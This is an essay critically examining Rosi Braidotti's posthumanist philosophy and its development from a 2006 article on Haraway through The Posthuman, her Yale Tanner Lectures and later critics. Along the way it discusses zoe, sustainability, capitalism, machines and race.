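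Braidotti's treatment of injustice is more troubling. She asks victims to suspend "the quest for both claims and compensation", arguing that no payment could match the suffering of the Nazi camps or slavery, and that the question "Why me?" has no answer. She is right about one of her examples, the painter Frida Kahlo, who happened to be on a bus when a tram hit it. But slavery was not an accident, since traders had reasons for what they did and made money from it. Descendants of the enslaved can ask for some of that money without supposing that it heals anything.

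Working through pain may help people live after an injustice, but it doesn't replace a remedy. Braidotti's model for this process is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which itself recommended reparations for victims. Shiva also defeated the neem patent by pressing a claim.

### The second-last glass

Change can also destroy people, and Braidotti says her generation lost many of its members to experiments with drugs, sex and politics. So affirmation needs a limit, and she finds it in the "threshold of sustainability" from the 2002 paper. A subject that stays within this threshold endures, meaning that it both lasts and bears hardship.

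Braidotti gives the clearest illustration in the same paper, where she recalls what Deleuze said about his early alcoholism. The last glass is the one that kills the drinker. The second-last matters because he can stop there, survive and drink again tomorrow. If a seventh glass would kill him, he stops at six to preserve his capacity to go on. Another drinker's limit might be three, so no general rule could set the limit for both.

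But he has to know that six is his limit. According to Braidotti, the signs of reaching a limit are bodily resistance, illness or nausea, warnings from other people, and a shrinking capacity for joy. These signs are unreliable, because alcohol dulls them and a liver can deteriorate for years before its owner feels anything. In *Affirmation versus Vulnerability* she adds fear and anxiety to the bodily signs, but she also lists both among the emotions people must work through when they give up a familiar identity. Braidotti doesn't explain how a woman who feels afraid as she leaves a marriage could tell whether her fear is a sign to stop or an emotion to work through.

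Another difficulty is that a pattern of life can last and still be an addiction, as with an alcoholic who stops at six glasses every night for thirty years. Braidotti sees this, remarking that a true addict always stops at the second-last glass. She avoids moral blame and accepts "whatever gets you through the day", from coffee to hard exercise, but she objects to addiction because it narrows what a person can become and shuts out encounters with others. Endurance therefore can't be her whole test. A sustainable life must also leave someone able to form new relations, and the drinker's does not, even if he stays healthy. This standard is more demanding than endurance alone, and more convincing.

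Braidotti also wants each generation to pass on a liveable world to the next. The comparison with a body is less helpful here, because the drinker feels his own nausea, whereas a factory that pollutes a river usually makes other people ill.

### Capital as "the great nomad"

Companies also profit from movement, mixture and new identities, so it is hard to see why affirming life's capacity to flow and to differ would harm them. Braidotti is aware of this problem. In 2002 she called advanced capitalism "the great nomad", and in *A Critical Cartography* she calls it a "difference engine" that packages hybrid and multicultural identities for sale. Her examples include fusion cooking and world music.

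Part of her reply is that this nomadism is selective, because goods cross borders far more freely than people do. The larger part relies on Deleuze's distinction between multiplying differences and changing their quality. In *Affirming the Affirmative*, Braidotti imagines "a thousand little sexes", each with its own club, music, clothes and drug, and dismisses them as more consumerism. Braidotti (2005), in *Die materielle Grundlage virtueller Subjektivität*, the German version of a 2003 essay, adds that the centre of power can fragment and still dominate. A qualitative change would have to remove the standard by which everyone else counts as different.

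For example, a seed company that sells farmers fifty patented varieties where it used to sell one has multiplied differences. But if the farmers set up an exchange in which anyone may save, breed and replant the seed, they have changed the relation between grower, plant and owner.

The distinction is useful, but it is easier to draw in hindsight. Organic farming began as a challenge to industrial agriculture, and supermarkets now charge extra for its products. It could count as a qualitative change that companies later captured, or as a new product line that sold slowly at first. Braidotti says that telling the two kinds of "becoming other" apart is the task of political theory and practice, but she gives no test for doing so. When she calls her own nomadic subject "strictly non-profit" in the prologue, she is only stating her aim.

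She also insists that zoe is "not neutral". It multiplies differences of power instead of removing them, and it is already marked by sex and race. This partly answers Haraway's doubts about setting life against the market, since Braidotti is not imagining an innocent force outside the economy. But it weakens the idea that affirming life is itself resistance. The same seed will grow in a field the company controls or in one that belongs to the exchange. The farmers' agreement about who may use the seed is what restrains the company. An ethics of zoe could give them a reason to want that agreement, by teaching them to see the seed as more than raw material. To keep the agreement, they would also need money, organisation and probably legal help, and her ethics offers little guidance on how to get these.

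## From the article to The Posthuman and its critics, 2007 to 2026

In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti (2013) asks what kind of subject people are becoming once neither "Man" nor the human species sets the standard. Whole sentences of the 2006 article reappear in the book, and the book's last section has the article's title, so the article looks like a step towards the book. Her references omit the article but include the interview with Haraway from the same journal issue, which she cites on page 33 as the place where Haraway "came out as a failed secularist".

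Page numbers for the article in this comparison are those of Braidotti's manuscript, not the journal.

| Passage | Article | *The Posthuman* | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oncomouse as sister and scapegoat | pp. 8–9 | p. 75 | Nearly word for word, but the mouse that "destabilizes the subject" now "also reconstructs the posthuman subject" |
| The dog as "a radical other, albeit a significant other" | pp. 9–10 | pp. 69–70 | A call for a "symbolic kinship system" becomes a call for a "system of representation" |
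| Bonds with "techno-others" | p. 9 | p. 103 | Haraway's project becomes Braidotti's own |
| The rejection of anti-foundationalism | p. 4 | pp. 51, 188 | A claim about post-humanism becomes a claim about the posthuman subject |
| "Thinkers of the future" | pp. 16–17 | pp. 191–192 | Feminist theory in general replaces Haraway as the example, and "visionary or spiritual fuel" loses the word "spiritual" |

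Between the article and *The Posthuman*, Braidotti turns her commentary on Haraway into material for her own theory, though the wording changes less. In the article, she presents the search for bonds with manufactured animals as the ethical part of Haraway's work, and it was Haraway who called the oncomouse her sister. Braidotti still credits her with that on page 75 of the book, but on page 195 she writes of "Dolly my sister and oncomouse as my totemic divinity".

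The article wasn't her only source for the book. She refers readers to *Transpositions* for the passage on thinkers of the future. Much of what she writes about zoe is older than the article. The she-wolf on page 80 and the force on page 193 that moves us "without asking for our permission" are both in the 2002 paper. The article is mainly an early version of some pages in the book's second chapter and conclusion.

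In 2006 Braidotti praised Haraway's thought as post-secular without explaining the word. She returned to the subject in a 2008 paper on feminism in the same journal and gave it a section in *The Posthuman*. There she argues that religious belief can support political action, and that secularism did not by itself free women. Following the historian Joan Scott, she points out that women's equality was not a priority for the French revolutionaries who separated church from state.

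### An accountable subject

In the article, as in 2002, an individual is a portion of forces stable enough to survive constant change, a definition that would also fit a whirlpool. On page 49 of *The Posthuman*, Braidotti describes "a relational subject constituted in and by multiplicity" that is "still grounded and accountable". She had praised accountability in Haraway, and now she makes it part of the definition. This excludes whirlpools, but it makes an old difficulty more pressing, because somebody has to answer for what a changing set of relations did in the past. She says only that there must be "at least some subject position", which need not be unitary or centred on humans.

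She also supplies the philosophical basis she left out in 2006. Spinoza, absent from the article, is now her "favourite philosopher", and she builds her theory on his monism. Terranova, in *Review of Rosi Braidotti, The Posthuman*, reads the book as an attempt to turn the crisis of the humanities into an opportunity for a new foundation.

### Zoe-centred egalitarianism

Zoe is barely present in the article but central to the book. On page 60 Braidotti defines it as "the dynamic, self-organizing structure of life itself", and calls "zoe-centred egalitarianism" the core of the turn away from human-centred thought. In the article she had credited Haraway with "bio-centered egalitarianism", and the new term drops the misleading prefix "bio".

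She explains this equality most clearly when she rejects a more familiar kind. The philosopher Peter Singer and other defenders of animals want to extend to other species a moral concern that humans used to reserve for themselves. The primatologist Frans de Waal finds empathy, and the beginnings of morality, in apes. Braidotti learns a good deal from de Waal but calls the general approach "compensatory humanism". She objects that it keeps the human as the standard, extends that standard to other species, and overlooks what is specific to animals. She would start from the relation between human and animal, which shapes both, and keep it "normatively neutral" so that people can find out what it might become.

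Her first complaint is fair, because people do tend to care most about the animals that resemble them. But neutrality is an odd thing to recommend when one side keeps the other in cages. A rule that hens must have room to spread their wings favors the hens without treating them as people, because it is based on knowledge of hens.

Braidotti gave the trade in living matter a few lines in the article and about five pages in The Posthuman (2013, 59 to 63). She had written about sweat and blood, but in the book she says that investors are after information. Drawing on the theorists Melinda Cooper and Patricia Clough, she discusses biological patents, DNA tests, brain imaging, iris recognition and, as a more banal case, Facebook.

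Braidotti also shows why her posthumanism needs both its halves. On page 65 she calls this economy post-anthropocentric but not necessarily post-humanist, since it leaves people unequal. Figures from 2003 in her introduction illustrate this inequality. Farm subsidies came to $803 for each cow in the European Union and $2,555 in Japan, while national income per person was $120 in Ethiopia and $360 in Bangladesh.

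The book's new figure is Dolly, the sheep that Scottish scientists cloned in 1996. Braidotti calls her "the icon of the posthuman condition" and describes her as a mix of organism and machine who was cut off from reproduction and died of rheumatism. Little of this is true. Dolly had arthritis, but vets put her down because of a lung disease, and she had given birth to six lambs after mating with a ram. The facts would have supported Braidotti's argument better, because Dolly came from a laboratory and still lived much like other sheep.

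### Machines

Machines appear mainly through the cyborg in the article, but in the book Braidotti makes them part of the subject. She starts from the biologist Francisco Varela's distinction between autopoietic systems, which produce themselves, as a cell makes the membrane that encloses it, and allopoietic systems, which produce something else, as a car plant makes cars. Varela reserved autopoiesis for organisms, but Guattari extended it to machines. Braidotti follows Guattari on page 94, where she calls machines "both intelligent and generative" and says that they develop through generations.

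They do, but a new generation of cars comes from engineers, suppliers and investors as well as from the machines in the plant. If anything maintains itself here, it is the whole arrangement, including the people. That idea would suit an ontology of relations better than a self-producing machine does, and it is closer to Haraway's view that nothing organizes itself alone.

Braidotti is more cautious about the morality of machines. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that technologies have a moral character of their own because they help shape people's moral decisions. She replies that technology is "normatively neutral". Her main evidence of machine autonomy is a 2012 report in *The Economist*, which predicted that humans would increasingly monitor armed robots ("on the loop") rather than fully control them ("in the loop").

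In her introduction, Braidotti had already described such a weapon, an American Predator drone that took part in the bombing of Muammar Gaddafi's convoy in Libya in October 2011. Its operator controlled it from a base outside Las Vegas. The word "neutral" doesn't quite fit an armed drone, since people chose to put missiles on it. Braidotti's idea of an assemblage fits it better, because the aircraft, the satellite link and the operator act together. But anyone investigating a strike would want to know who gave the order. *The Economist* proposed detailed logs, and laws to settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault. Braidotti welcomes this practical approach, and she needs it, because such rules separate the parts of the assemblage again so that someone in it can be held responsible.

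### The same title at Yale

On 1 and 2 March 2017 Braidotti gave the Tanner Lectures at Yale as *Posthuman, All Too Human: The Memoirs and Aspirations of a Posthumanist*. The first lecture is about the posthuman subject and its ethics, and the second is about what she calls the "critical posthumanities" in the university. The lectures are not an expanded version of the article, and Haraway is less prominent in them, as one of many thinkers discussed. The memoirs are mostly about texts and teachers, including Foucault, Irigaray and Deleuze, with whom she studied in Paris.

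In the 2006 article, Braidotti treated post-humanism and post-anthropocentrism as two sides of Haraway's work. In her Yale lectures, she defines the posthuman itself as their convergence and says that its effects are "more than the sum of its parts". Her emphasis in process ontology also shifts, from the idea that relations come before substances to a view of time in which the present is both a record of what we are ceasing to be and the seed of what we are becoming. This view appeared briefly in 2006, when Braidotti remarked, following Deleuze, that Foucault's diagrams of power describe "what we have already ceased to be".

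At Yale Braidotti also extends the equality of zoe to technology. She says intelligence and the capacity to produce knowledge are spread across living matter and "self-organizing technological networks". This follows from her monism, in which technology belongs to the same single matter as everything else. But a page later she describes thinking as "what being alive feels like" and doesn't explain how that could apply to a network.

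Braidotti's example of artificial meat is more down to earth. In 2013 researchers at Maastricht University made a hamburger from stem cells, at a cost of $325,000. Braidotti asks why it disgusts people and what they miss "now that matter has emancipated itself from bound organisms". Yet she has just mentioned that the cells grew in calf serum, which comes from the blood of calves. She seems to overlook that the burger still depended on an animal's body, even though relations are central to her philosophy.

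Braidotti developed the themes of the lectures in *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019). In *Posthuman Feminism* (2022), she argued that feminists had helped create posthuman thought, not merely applied it.

### Is there a posthuman condition?

In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, Susen (2022) uses Braidotti's work to examine whether a "posthuman condition" has arisen in recent decades. Braidotti's evidence for one is thin. She opens *The Posthuman* with a school shooting in Finland, cattle fed on meat, the death of Gaddafi, and a cognitive scientist's attack on the humanities. The Finnish killer wore a T-shirt saying "Humanity is overrated", but that is evidence about him rather than the age, and it is hard to see what single condition the four examples share.

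Braidotti's best defence is that she offers the posthuman as a "navigational tool", which only has to be useful. The example of the subsidised cow suggests that it sometimes is. But she also told her Yale audience that the posthuman is "our historical condition", which is a claim about the world and needs more support than a few striking examples.

One can also accept most of her criticism of humanism and still see no need for the prefix "post-". Braidotti herself quotes the literary critic Edward Said, who thought it possible to be "critical of Humanism in the name of Humanism". She admits that her own ideals are compatible with the best humanist values, and names freedom as her favourite. She replies that nobody can separate the good in humanism from the bad, because individualism breeds egotism and self-determination can turn into domination. But almost any ideal can go wrong like that,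 including her own. Her argument about animals is better, since Said's wider humanism would still be about human beings and would not change the status of the oncomouse.

The dispute over the prefix matters more to people whose humanity others have denied. The sociologist Paul Gilroy regards colonialism and fascism as betrayals of Enlightenment ideals that are worth defending. Braidotti acknowledges on page 47 that theorists of race distrust the dismantling of a position they "never gained the right to", but then counts Gilroy among the posthumanists. Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, a scholar of Black literature and thought, asked in her 2015 essay *Outer Worlds* whose conception of humanity posthumanists proposed to move beyond, and criticised their silence about race.

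Braidotti draws on the anti-colonial writers Frantz Fanon and Aimé Césaire and insists that "we" are not all one and the same. But she can be careless with anti-colonial history. At Yale she said that Toussaint L'Ouverture "almost succeeded" in establishing an independent Haitian government before the French put him down. The French did capture him, but the revolution went on without him, and Haiti became independent in 1804. Formerly enslaved people took up the claim of universal equality, fought for it and won, which is awkward for anyone who treats that ideal mainly as a way of excluding people.

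### Figures, violence and living matter

Figurations such as Dolly and the oncomouse may also be less politically useful than they seem. On page 191 Braidotti lists criteria for a posthuman ethics, including being non-profit, acting collectively and accepting "viral contaminations". These describe a spirit in which to act, but they wouldn't help a parliament decide whether to allow patents on animals. She could answer that people rarely demand a change they can't picture. British abolitionists understood this and circulated the image of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", but they also had a bill to put before Parliament.

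Another objection is that violence happens to bodies, so a philosophy that puts relations first will fail to account for it. If a person is a passing arrangement within life, a killing might seem to be only a rearrangement. Braidotti invites this reading when she writes of "death as an impersonal event". She can answer it with Spinoza's ratio of motion, because destroying that ratio destroys the individual, whatever becomes of the parts. Attention to relations also helps identify more of the people responsible, such as the drone operator outside Las Vegas. It accounts less well for the experience of mourners, to whom the death is personal.

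Her vitalism is harder to defend. Claire Colebrook, whom Braidotti thanks in the book as a formidable reader, argued in *Death of the PostHuman* (2014) that posthumanists tend to take qualities such as mindfulness and connectedness away from "Man" and then give them to life as a whole. This criticism fits Braidotti well. She complains that defenders of animals humanize them, but on page 56 she describes matter as driven by "the desire for self-expression".

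Braidotti also slides from living matter to matter in general. On page 60 she writes that matter is intelligent because "informational codes" drive it. That makes some sense for a cell, which has DNA, but none for a stone. At Yale she offered a more modest version, in which thinking is the power to affect and be affected, and different things have it in different degrees. A stone warming in the sun would count as thinking by that definition. There is no need to object to calling matter intelligent in this sense, but then its intelligence is no reason to treat a mouse any better than a stone.
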